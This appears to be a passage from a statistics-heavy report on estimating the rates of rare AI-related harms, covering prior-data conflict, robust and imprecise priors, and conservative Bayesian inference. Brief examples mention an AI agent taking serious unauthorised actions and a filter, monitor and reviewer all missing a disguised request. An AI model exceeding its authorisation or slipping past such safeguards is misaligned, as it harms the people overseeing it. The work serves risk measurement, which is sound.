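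Entering evidence about one attack updates the analyst's beliefs about that attack. Updating the probabilities for future attacks takes a separate calculation that combines the experts' estimates with data from many cases. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as a hypothetical dataset whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Experts are often overconfident, so their record on questions with known answers would be a better basis for setting that size.

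Networks get large quickly. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, while one with ten causes needs 1,024. Nodes that record only success or failure may leave out partial successes, the main information a near miss provides. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Modelling every correlation separately isn't practical either, since ten nodes have 45 pairs. Linking each node to one shared capability needs only ten links, which is a reasonable compromise when data are sparse. However, experts would have to estimate the strength of those links, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about such extra quantities can cancel the benefit of including them.

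### When to update again

The four update triggers from the 2026 workshop call for different changes to the model.

| Trigger | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| A new capability evaluation | Update the nodes it tests, allowing for the transfer gap |
| A newly documented attack campaign | Update the attempts and every step the attackers reached |
| A significantly more capable AI model | Build new priors for the nodes that depend on capability |
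| The failure of a core assumption | Change the structure of the model, then review the affected nodes |

The last trigger is easy to miss because nobody may be checking the assumption. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier AI models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Workshop participants suggested recording the assumptions behind each number, along with the evidence for them and the modellers' confidence in them. Someone can then check the list whenever new information arrives. An entry such as "agents with internet access will use it only to download tools" would have been due for review with each new generation of models.

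Updating on a fixed schedule is not enough on its own, but updating only after incidents biases the estimated rate upward if the analyst leaves out the quiet time between them. Suppose the rate of attempts has a gamma(1, 1) prior and the first attempt comes after three years. The correct posterior is gamma(2, 4), with a mean of 0.5 attempts a year. Counting only the year of the attempt gives gamma(2, 2), with a mean of 1. A yearly update is therefore useful even when nothing has happened, as long as someone was watching for attempts throughout the year.

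## When the prior decides the answer, and when the data contradict it

Updating on a year without incidents often changes an estimate by 1% or less. The posterior is then nearly the same as the panel's estimate, but a reader who sees only the posterior may think it came from data. To avoid this, the analyst can state the prior's *effective sample size*, the amount of data that would carry as much information as the prior.

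The effective sample size of a conjugate prior follows directly from the update. It is *b* years for a gamma(*a*, *b*) prior and *a* + *b* trials for a beta(*a*, *b*) prior, so the gamma(1.53, 10.63) prior in the initiating-event example was equivalent to 10.6 years of data. According to *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008), when a dataset has ten observations, a prior equivalent to one observation is reasonable, while a prior equivalent to 20 dominates the result.

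### Priors with no simple count

Morita and colleagues also define the effective sample size for other priors. The analyst starts with a very vague prior that has the same mean as the real one, then calculates the expected curvature of its log density after updating on 1, 2, 3 or more observations. The effective sample size is the number of observations at which this curvature best matches that of the real prior, with both measured at the prior mean. It depends on the kind of data as well as on the prior. A gamma prior has an effective sample size of *b* years if the data are counts of failures, but *a* failures if the data are the times between them.

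Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, show that definitions of a prior's effective sample size agree for conjugate priors but can disagree badly for others. They propose a further test. If a prior is worth 67 observations and the analyst collects 100 more, the posterior should be worth 167 on average. For one heavy-tailed prior, a method based on variances gave a size of 33 and the method of Morita and colleagues gave 133. After 100 simulated observations, the prior sizes implied by the two posteriors were 62 and 83. The definition that Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer gave 67 both before and after. It divides the prior's curvature by the information in one observation at every possible value of the unknown quantity, then averages the ratio over the prior.

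In their medical example, eight earlier trials had given a placebo to 513 patients with a chronic inflammatory disease. Because response rates varied between trials, those 513 patients provided only about as much information for a new trial as 37 of its own patients would. The method of Morita and colleagues gave 57 or 91, depending on whether the prior was approximated by a mixture of two or three beta distributions, even though the two curves were nearly the same. According to the documentation for RBesT's *ess* function, which calculates these effective sample sizes, this method can be very optimistic for such mixtures.

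The number of years of data to which a lognormal prior is equivalent depends on the unknown event rate λ. On the scale of ln λ, a year of Poisson data carries information equal to λ, while the prior carries a constant 1/σ², so the prior is equivalent to 1/(σ²λ) years of data. For the small-break prior (median 0.001 a year, error factor 10), that is 51 years if the true rate is 0.01 a year, 510 if it is 0.001, and 5,100 if it is 0.0001. Matching variances gives an overall figure of 62 years, the method of Morita and colleagues gives about 190 if the vague prior is also lognormal, and the method of Neuenschwander and colleagues gives about 1,360. Measuring this prior in events is more useful because, whatever the true rate, the prior is equivalent to the time in which 1/σ² events would be expected, here about half an event.

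### How slowly event-free years change an estimate

If no events occur in *t* years, the mean of a gamma prior falls from a/b to a/(b + t), so it takes *b* years without an event to halve. The next table applies this to a harm with a prior mean of one event in 1,000 years.

| Prior for the yearly rate | 90% credible interval | Fall in the mean after 10 event-free years | Event-free years needed to halve the mean |
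|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(0.5, 500) | 0.000004 to 0.0038 | 2% | 500 |
| gamma(1, 1000) | 0.00005 to 0.0030 | 1% | 1,000 |
| gamma(4, 4000) | 0.0003 to 0.0019 | 0.2% | 4,000 |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 0.00004 to 0.0038 | 5% | 390 |

The lognormal's mean falls fastest at first because much of it comes from high rates, which even a short quiet period makes less likely. The decline then slows, and halving the mean again takes about 1,450 more years.

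Software engineers encountered this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the reliability required of critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour had prompted the 1993 paper. With a Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean would fall to that level only after 500 million failure-free hours, or about 57,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

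Running many copies at once shortens the wait. If people use a coding agent for 4 million hours a year, accumulating 500 million hours takes 125 years. With a hundred times as much use, it takes 15 months. But all of that use has to involve the same version of the agent and be varied enough to count as independent trials. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, there is only one world to observe, so each calendar year adds only one year of exposure. The data therefore provide almost no support for a claim that such a harm has become much less likely because it hasn't happened lately, whatever the posterior is.

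### When a dominant prior is a mistake

A prior can outweigh the data and still be sound. The beta(300, 700) prior from the older phishing records, for example, should barely move after 20 more attempts of the same kind. The problem arises when the prior's precision came from fitting a curve and nobody knew enough to justify it.

Fitting a gamma prior to a panel's interval can easily give the prior a weight that doesn't reflect how much the panel knows. Suppose a panel gives a 90% interval from 0.0018 to 0.024 events a year. A gamma(2, 200) fits, so the prior is worth 200 years of observation. A second panel is just as unsure in relative terms but judges a different harm to be ten times rarer, with an interval from 0.00018 to 0.0024. The fit is now gamma(2, 2000), so this prior is worth 2,000 years, although the second panel knows no more than the first. The ratio between the ends of the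 interval determines *a*, and *b* then depends on how rare the panel thinks the event is.

It is therefore better to question a panel about *a* than about *b*. A gamma(2, 200) prior represents about as much knowledge as a record containing two events. For a harm that has never happened, the panel needs some other basis for that much confidence, such as a good understanding of the obstacles an attacker faces. If it has none, its range should be wider.

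Morita and colleagues recommend telling the experts the effective size of their priors so that they can revise their answers. In the paper's example, a trial of two cancer drugs, the priors for each drug alone were worth 547 and 757 patients. That was acceptable because doctors had used both drugs extensively. Morita and colleagues say that if the priors had been based on earlier trials of around 100 patients each, the investigator should have reconsidered them. The prior for how the drugs interact was worth 0.01 patients, which was also right because there were no data on the combination.

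### Three events when the prior expected none

The first panel's prior for its harm was gamma(2, 200), with a mean of 0.01 a year. Suppose the harm then happens three times in five years, a raw rate of 0.6 a year. The posterior is gamma(5, 205), with a mean of 0.024 a year and a 90% interval from 0.0096 to 0.045.

This posterior is hard to believe. Because the prior counts as 200 years of data, the five new years get only 2.4% of the weight in the posterior mean, whether they contain no events or 30. The interval has also narrowed relative to its mean, even though the new data were surprising under the prior. Even after the update, the model gives only about a 4 in 10,000 chance of three or more events in the next five years, as happened in the last five.

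*Prior-data conflict* occurs when the observed data were very improbable under the prior. To check for it, the analyst uses the formula from the discussion of empirical Bayes to calculate the prior probability of each possible count. Here the probabilities are 0.952 for no events, 0.046 for one, 0.0017 for two and 0.00006 for three. The chance of three or more is about 6 in 100,000.

This is a version of a check that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) explains that the analyst picks a summary of the data and compares its observed value with the values the prior predicted. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov argued that the summary should contain only what affects the likelihood, which for a constant rate and a known exposure is the total count. Their p-value is the prior probability of all results no more probable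 than the observed one, which here is again 6 in 100,000. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) notes that with continuous data, the p-value can depend on how the analyst expresses the summary. A later version of the check removes this defect, which doesn't affect counts.

The NRC's handbook on parameter estimation applies the same idea by calculating the prior probability of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. For Kelly and Smith, the last step of every Bayesian analysis is to check the model, the data and the prior. They also recommend checking that the prior is consistent with the data the analyst expects, which can be done before any data arrive.

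#### When the data only look surprising

Comparing the raw rate with the prior by eye can suggest a conflict that is not there. The small-break prior had a mean of 0.0027 accidents per reactor-year, which gives an expected total of between five and six in 2,102 reactor-years. None occurred, but the prior was wide enough to give this result a probability of about one in four, so the data do not contradict it.

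Lin and Johnson ask for software that warns users when the data lie near or beyond the edge of the prior. They point out that the CAFTA program gives users a posterior mean but no graph. A warning would be useful, but theirs would go off too often. A record without failures has a raw rate of zero, which is beyond the edge of any lognormal prior, so it would always trigger the warning. Their gas turbine had no failures in 493 hours, but the prior had given that result a probability of about one in three. The software should calculate the probability the prior gave to the observed data instead of checking where the raw rate falls.

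#### What the check can miss

Passing the check is weak evidence for a prior when data are sparse. Suppose the true rate in the worked case were 0.1 a year, ten times the prior's mean, and the analyst investigates any result with a prior probability below 1 in 100. An investigation would require at least two events, and the chance of seeing that many in five years is 9%. A looser threshold catches more errors but creates false alarms. With a threshold of 1 in 20, a model with 40 nodes could produce two false alarms even if every prior were right.

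A very wide prior passes almost any check for conflict with the data. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that, for probabilities of several categories, a uniform prior always gives a p-value of 1. Making every prior vague would therefore avoid conflict, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that this biases the analysis. In a test of whether a quantity has a particular value, a very vague prior spreads the alternative hypothesis's probability over values that the data rule out, so the test favours the tested value almost automatically.

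### What to investigate first

A small p-value shows that the prior, the data and the model don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the model first, and the prior only if the model passes. The two checks use different parts of the data. For example, the model check can use the dates of the events to test whether the rate was constant. The prior check can then use the total count, which contains all the information about the rate if it is constant.

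In the worked case, suppose all three events happened in the fifth year, just after the release of a much more capable AI model. If the rate were constant, the chance that all three would fall in that year is (1/5)³, or 0.8%. The panel may then have been right about the first four years, and the analyst should treat the fifth year as a new node with a new prior.

Before concluding that the experts were wrong, the analyst should also check whether the data describe the event the panel had in mind. If two of the three events were near misses, the count falls to one. Under the prior, the probability of at least one event was 4.8%, and the posterior mean would be 0.015. The count also falls to one if a single group carried out all three in one campaign and the panel had campaigns in mind.

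Mismatched exposure can explain a conflict completely. Suppose the panel gave a rate per company, and the three events come from 60 companies watched for five years. The exposure is then 300 company-years, for which the prior mean implies three events. The posterior is gamma(5, 500), and its mean is still 0.01. Incomplete reporting can explain why no events were seen when the panel expected many, but it can't explain an excess. If only one event in ten becomes public, three reports in five years are even more surprising.

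If the definition, the exposure and the assumption of a constant rate are all correct, the experts were probably wrong. The analyst should then check the same panel's other estimates, because a shared mistake about AI capabilities or attackers' motives would have affected several nodes. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* also mentions ways to check the components of a prior separately. This would help when a reported count depends on both an incident rate and a reporting probability, each with its own prior.

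### A prior that can give way

An analyst can prepare for conflict between the prior and the data by building in the possibility that the panel is wrong. A *robust mixture prior* does this by putting most of the probability on the experts' distribution and the rest on a much vaguer one. In the worked case, the analyst might put 90% on gamma(2, 200) and 10% on gamma(0.5, 0.5).

The update has two parts. Each component is updated in the usual way, and the weights then change according to how well each component predicted the count. The experts' component had given three events in five years a probability of 0.000055, and the vague one had given it 0.071. The new weight on the vague component is

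(0.1 × 0.071) / (0.1 × 0.071 + 0.9 × 0.000055) = 0.993

The vague component's posterior is gamma(3.5, 5.5), with a mean of 0.636, and the experts' is gamma(5, 205), with a mean of 0.024. The weighted mean of the two is 0.63, compared with 0.024 under the experts' prior alone. The next table shows that the effect of adding the vague component depends on the data.

| Events in 5 years | Raw rate | Posterior mean, experts' prior alone | Posterior mean, mixture | Weight on the vague component |
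|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.013 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.39 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.63 | 99% |

With no events, the mixture's estimate stays close to the experts' estimate. A single event raises it to more than five times what the experts' prior alone would give, which may be too much if the event is poorly documented.

The choice of 10% hardly matters when the conflict is strong. With 1% on the vague component, the posterior mean after three events is still 0.59. The choice of vague component matters more. If it were gamma(0.5, 5) instead of gamma(0.5, 0.5), the posterior mean would fall to 0.34. The vague component also affects the estimate before any data arrive. Because gamma(0.5, 0.5) has a mean of one event a year, the mixture's prior mean is 0.109, eleven times the panel's. An analyst who used the mixture to calculate expected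 harm at that point would get a figure that comes mostly from the vague component, which doesn't represent anyone's specific belief. A vague component with a mean nearer the panel's upper limit would reduce this problem, but the estimate would then respond less to surprising data.

Mixtures also make estimates less precise when the experts are right. Neuenschwander and colleagues measured this loss in a cancer trial that pooled ten types of tumour. With full pooling, the estimate for a type with only two patients was as precise as one based on 54 patients. Giving a 10% weight to the possibility that the type was unlike the others reduced this to 43, and a 50% weight reduced it to 18. The loss from a 10% weight therefore seems reasonable in exchange for protection against a prior that is wrong by a factor of 60.

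A prior with a heavier upper tail lets the estimate move a little further toward the data, even without a mixture. After three events, a lognormal with the same 90% interval as gamma(2, 200) would give a posterior mean of about 0.047, twice the gamma's but still far below the raw rate.

### Changing the prior after seeing the data

If the analyst didn't prepare a mixture, they must decide whether to keep the contradicted prior or replace it. According to *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, it is wrong to keep the prior unless there are clearly enough data to overwhelm it. The paper suggests replacing it with a weaker prior that avoids the conflict. Three events are too few to overwhelm a prior worth 200 years, so some replacement is justified.

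However, the analyst now knows which result each replacement prior will give. Keeping the experts' prior gives a rate of 0.024 a year, a weak gamma(0.5, 5) gives 0.35, and gamma(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.64. If a company has to stop a project when the rate exceeds 0.5 a year, the choice between two equally defensible weak priors determines whether it has to stop. Centring the new prior on the observed rate is worse, because that counts the three events twice.

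Analysts can also introduce a less visible bias through their choice of when to look for problems. They naturally re-examine the definition, the exposure and the experts after an alarming result, but may accept a reassuring one without question. If a panel's prior is gamma(20, 10), with a mean of two events a year, the probability of seeing none in five years is 3 in 10,000. Seeing none would deserve the same investigation as an alarming result, starting with whether anyone would have reported the events.

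The best protection against choosing a new prior to fit the data is to record the threshold for the conflict check and the fallback prior before the data arrive, along with the panel's estimate. If it is too late for that, the analyst can report the original result next to the revised one and say that the revision came after the conflict. A second panel that hasn't seen the data could also supply the new prior, if the analyst can find one.

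### What to report

A published estimate should show the prior and posterior side by side, along with the posterior from a weak prior such as the Jeffreys prior. Morita and colleagues suggest also including each prior's effective sample size. In the worked case, suppose a company will pay for extra monitoring if the expected rate is above 0.1 a year.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval | Extra monitoring |
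|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, gamma(2, 200) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.0096 to 0.045 | No |
| Mixture with 10% on gamma(0.5, 0.5) | 0.109 | 0.63 | 0.19 to 1.3 | Yes |
| Jeffreys | None | 0.70 | 0.22 to 1.4 | Yes |

The analyst should then calculate which prior would reverse the decision. If the analyst keeps the panel's mean of 0.01 and changes only its weight, the posterior mean is (0.01*b* + 3)/(*b* + 5), which equals 0.1 when *b* is about 28. The company can skip the monitoring only if it believes that the panel's estimate carries more information than 28 years of observation. If the analyst instead keeps the shape of 2 and shifts the whole prior upward, the decision changes at a prior mean of 0.044, so the panel's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 4.4. These two numbers are easier for a manager to judge than a gamma distribution. When no single prior seems defensible, the analyst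 can report the range of results from many priors.

Sometimes the choice of prior almost entirely determines the estimate but doesn't change the decision. If ten years had passed without an event, the experts' prior would give a posterior mean of 0.0095 and the Jeffreys prior would give 0.05. The second estimate is about five times the first, but neither would justify the extra monitoring.

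## Using a set of priors instead of one

Sometimes the experts haven't said enough to determine one prior. They may disagree, or an expert may state only a bound, such as "less than one in ten". Many distributions fit a statement like that, and choosing one adds beliefs the expert never expressed. The analyst can instead keep a set of priors, update each one by Bayes' theorem, and report the lowest and highest posterior means. Statisticians call this *imprecise probability*.

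Suppose two experts estimate the probability that an attacker with AI help completes some step. One gives beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1, and the other gives beta(4, 6), with a mean of 0.4. Averaging the means gives 0.25, which neither expert believes. If 3 of 10 comparable trials then succeed, updating each prior separately gives posterior means of 0.20 and 0.35. With 30 successes in 100 trials instead, the posterior means would be 0.28 and 0.31. The gap between the two posterior means shows how much the estimate still depends on which expert's prior is used.

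### Walley's model for a probability

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposes using a set of priors when there is no prior information. Using the example of predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown, he argues that the prediction should not depend on how the analyst lists the possible outcomes. With a uniform prior, it does. If none of 10 attacks succeeded, a uniform prior over "success" and "failure" gives a success probability of 1/12, or 0.083. If the analyst splits failures into "detected", "blocked" and "abandoned", a uniform prior over the four outcomes gives 1/14, or 0.071, although nothing about the attacks has changed.

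Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* handles any number of outcomes. With only success and failure, it is a set of beta priors that all have the same strength, s, but whose mean, t, can be anything between 0 and 1:

beta(st, s(1 − t))

After x successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (x + st)/(n + s). Setting t to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range:

lower = x/(n + s)

upper = (x + s)/(n + s)

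| Data | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 successes in 10 | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0 successes in 100 | 0 to 0.010 | 0 to 0.020 | 0 to 0.091 |
| 3 successes in 10 | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.65 |

These are ranges for the posterior mean, and a credible interval would be wider. With no successes in 10 trials and s = 2, the prior at the upper end gives a posterior mean of 0.167 but a 95th percentile of 0.36.

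The parameter s is the effective sample size of every prior in the set. It controls how fast the range narrows, since the width is s/(n + s) and falls to one half after s trials. Analysts typically use s = 2, though "not without controversy", according to Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*. One advantage of s = 2 is that the range always includes the posterior means from both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior. Neither the data nor the experts determine s. When the count is zero, the upper end of the range is roughly s/n, so doubling s nearly doubles it. For a harm that has never happened, the analyst's choice of s therefore affects the upper end about as much as the number of trials does.

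### Sets that never learn

If an analyst avoids choosing s by including every possible prior, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many trials there are. The set always contains priors with an s much larger than the number of trials, which the data hardly move, and some of these have means near 0 and others near 1. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove more generally that if the set starts out completely uninformative, the analyst learns nothing from updating every prior separately, no matter how strong the data are. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this problem "belief inertia".

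For a yearly rate, experts have to state at least the highest prior mean they would consider, as well as the prior's strength. A gamma prior with mean m and a strength of b years gives a posterior mean of (x + bm)/(b + t) after x events in t years. Troffaes and colleagues point out that if m has no upper limit, neither does this estimate, whatever the data. If the highest m is 0.05 a year and b is 20 years, 20 event-free years lower the upper estimate to 0.025.

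### Dilation

A set of priors can also give a wider range after an observation than before it, sometimes no matter what the observation is. This is called *dilation*.

Suppose a coin is fair, so the probability of heads, H, is exactly 1/2. An unrelated event, A, is independent of the coin and has an unknown probability, a, between 0 and 1. A witness who knows both outcomes reports that H and A agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. Then

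P(agree) = a/2 + (1 − a)/2 = 1/2

P(H and agree) = P(H and A) = a/2

P(H given agree) = (a/2)/(1/2) = a

The probability of heads is now a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported that H and A disagree, it would be 1 − a, which has the same range. The analyst knows in advance that either report will replace an exact probability of heads with the full range from 0 to 1.

The same algebra applies to a monitoring tool of unknown accuracy. Suppose half of an AI company's security alerts are real, and a new tool classifies each alert correctly with probability a, whether or not the alert is real. If the tool labels an alert "real", the probability that the alert is real is a.

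Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, investigated when dilation occurs. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994), they note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. For example, a bet on the coin that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected gain of 50 cents. Someone who judges bets by their worst expected value accepts it before hearing the witness. After either report, the worst case is a certain loss of $10, so the same person refuses, even though accepting the bet and ignoring the witness would have had an expected gain of 50 cents for every possible value of a.

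Dilation can also be defended, because the report may not be independent of the coin even though A is. If a is 1, "agree" means heads, and if a is 0, it means tails. The report is irrelevant only if a is exactly 1/2. An analyst who knows nothing about a doesn't know what the report means, and the range from 0 to 1 correctly represents this. Keeping the probability at 1/2 would mean assuming that the monitoring tool is no better or worse than a coin flip.

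This defence convincingly describes what the analyst knows about one particular alert. The bet shows that the person's decision rule is at fault, because refusing whichever report arrives is worse than a policy that was available from the start. Augustin, in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, argues more generally that with a set of priors, updating first and deciding afterwards can lead to worse decisions than choosing in advance how to respond to each possible result.

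Another option is to change the updating rule, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one motivation for exploring alternatives. But the alternatives have problems too. Gong and Meng consider a version of the puzzle in which A is a boxer's victory over a wrestler. Dempster's rule, one alternative, keeps the coin at 1/2, but it also gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2 after either report, even though nobody knew anything about the fight. In another puzzle, one of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be spared, and a guard tells prisoner A the name of another prisoner who won't be. Dempster's rule raises A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives, which can't be right.

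Even a little knowledge about *a* narrows the range of probabilities considerably. If the company knows that the monitoring tool is right at least half the time, the label "real" gives a probability between 0.5 and 1, and "false" gives one between 0 and 0.5. Testing the tool on alerts with known answers would narrow both ranges further.

### Making a conflict widen the range

In Walley's basic model, the width of the range depends on the number of trials but not on their results. A result that conflicts with the experts' estimates therefore leaves the range as narrow as one that confirms them. Walter and Augustin (2009) solve this in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* by letting the strength of the prior vary as well as its mean.

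*On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* (Walter, Augustin and Coolen, 2011) gives an example in which the prior mean is between 0.4 and 0.7 and the prior carries the weight of one to five trials. After three successes in six trials, the posterior mean is between 0.45 and 0.59. After six successes in six trials, it is between 0.73 and 0.96, a range 1.7 times as wide. If the prior's weight were fixed at five trials, the range after six successes would be 0.73 to 0.86, no wider than the range after three.

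The same method works for the harm that the panel expected once in a century but that happened three times in five years. Suppose the experts put the mean rate between 0.005 and 0.02 a year, and nobody is sure whether their knowledge should carry as much weight as 20 years of data or 200.

| Events in 5 years | Range with a strength of 200 years | Range with a strength of 20 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
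| 0 | 0.0049 to 0.020 | 0.0040 to 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.0098 to 0.024 | 0.0098 to 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.020 to 0.034 | 0.020 to 0.14 |

Letting the prior's strength vary barely affects the range when no events occur, but makes it eight times as wide after three events. The set keeps the panel's answer as one end of the range, whereas a mixture prior moved the estimate to 0.63. The upper end is still far below the raw rate of 0.6, because even the weakest prior in the set carries as much weight as 20 years of data. An analyst who thinks the panel might know almost nothing has to include a much weaker prior.

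Walter and colleagues criticise the method because the extra widening begins as soon as the observed success rate leaves the experts' range, however few trials there have been. A single trial has a success rate of either 0 or 1, so it counts as a conflict with nearly any range. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) describes a refinement that also narrows the range when the data agree especially well with the prior.

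### Failures with a common cause

Troffaes and colleagues applied these ideas to *common-cause failures*, in which one cause disables several backup components at once. Their example, from Kelly and Atwood, is a system with four identical components. The analyst expects 95% of failure events to involve one component, 3% two, 1.5% three and 0.5% all four. Of the 36 recorded failure events, 35 involved one component and one involved two.

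| Prior | Estimated share of failures that involve all four |
|---|---|
| Analyst's means, s = 2 | 0.00026 |
| Analyst's means, s = 10 | 0.0011 |
| Uniform | 0.025 |
| Analyst's means, s from 1 to 10 | 0.00014 to 0.0011 |

The first three priors give estimates that differ by a factor of almost 100. Troffaes and colleagues rightly reject s = 2 because it lets a count of zero change the estimate too quickly. If 0.5% of failures involved all four components, there would be an 83% chance of seeing none in 36 failures, so the record is very weak evidence against that figure. Yet with s = 2 the estimate falls from 0.005 to 0.00026, a factor of 19. This happens because the prior's shape is far below 0.5 (here 0.01), as in the small-break example.

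They recommend a range for s and suggest questions for setting it. The upper value is the number of single failures that would persuade the analyst to halve the highest estimate for multiple failures. The lower value is the number of multiple failures that would persuade the analyst to halve the lowest estimate for single ones. For this system they choose 10 and 1. However, even s = 10 reduces the estimate for all four components by a factor of 4.6, so the whole range is probably too low. It might help to ask the analyst for a separate upper value for each kind of failure, because ten single failures are much weaker evidence about the rarest kind than about double failures.

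For the overall failure rate, Troffaes and colleagues keep the prior's strength fixed for simplicity. Their example uses fictional but representative numbers for two power lines. The prior range, based on national statistics, is 0.175 to 0.525 failures per line per year, but these lines had 14 failures in 24 line-years, or 0.58 a year. With a strength of three years, the posterior range is 0.54 to 0.58. This is entirely above the prior range and much narrower, so a reader would see no sign that the data and the prior conflict. Letting the strength vary from one to ten years would have given a range of 0.46 to 0.58.

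AI developers who rely on several safeguards have a similar problem. If a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer can all miss the same disguised request, the rate at which all three fail together matters most, and developers will usually have recorded no such failures.

### The worst prior that fits what the expert said

Regulators often want to know how confident they can be that a failure rate is below some limit. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2011 for critical software, the set contains every prior consistent with what the expert was willing to assert. The result is the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give.

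*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a new car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers and says nothing else about its fatality rate. How many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver?

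Write θ for the engineer's confidence, ε for the target rate and p for the human rate. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, since this is the rate within the target that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence in the claim is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

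Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives the miles needed. The 60% row in the next table comes from the same formula, and the last row is a conventional RAND Corporation calculation that uses no prior.

| Confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 60% | 235 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| No prior | 275 million |

The method accepts the engineer's statement as given and is conservative about everything else. Reducing the stated confidence from 90% to 60% more than triples the required miles, so overconfidence is as serious a problem here as with any other prior. The method does prevent the error of claiming that the car is safer than the engineer's target, however many miles it drives. The engineer gave no reason to believe in rates below the target, so the least favourable prior gives them no probability.

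Earlier versions of the method covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to allow a few failures, because self-driving cars sometimes crash. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also allows for tests that aren't independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds the usual condition that all the tests use the same version of the software.

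Suppose a developer is 80% confident that an AI agent takes serious unauthorised actions in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 17,300 tasks without such an action. If the developer were initially only 20% confident, the number would be 48,100.

The worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the wrong one always gives an overly optimistic result. After 1,000 clean tasks, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the developer's claim has a posterior mean of 2.7 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks. Moving the 20% of doubt from just above 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900 raises that mean to 9.5 per 100,000, which is the figure an analyst needs when calculating expected harm.

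### When the range includes the threshold

After three events in five years, the posterior range for the rate of the harm the panel had assessed was 0.020 to 0.14 events a year. The company had decided to pay for extra monitoring if the rate was above 0.1. The range includes rates above and below that threshold, so the company can't decide from the estimate alone.

The company can first check which of the experts' disagreements affects the decision. With a prior mean of 0.005, the estimate is above 0.1 if the panel's knowledge is worth less than 26 years of data. With a prior mean of 0.02, the cutoff is 31 years. The experts' disagreement about the mean therefore hardly affects the decision, and the company should ask them what their confidence is based on. Waiting for data would take much longer, because bringing the whole range of estimates down to 0.1 would require nine more years without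 an event. Raising the whole range above 0.1 within the next year would require about 17 more events.

If the company has to decide now, it needs a rule for choosing with a range of estimates, and reasonable rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose each event costs $10 million, and monitoring costs $1 million a year and prevents every event. Without monitoring, the expected loss is between $0.2 million and $1.4 million a year. A company that wants to minimise its worst-case expected cost pays for monitoring, because $1 million is less than $1.4 million. A company that wants to minimise its largest possible regret goes without monitoring, because that can cost at most $0.4 million a year more than the better choice, while monitoring can cost up to $0.8 million more.

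The worst-case rule makes more sense if an event could bankrupt the company or harm people who never agreed to the risk, because dollar averages then leave out much of what is at stake. The regret rule is easier to defend when the company can afford either error and can change its mind next year. As with a fallback prior, the company should choose its rule before the data arrive.
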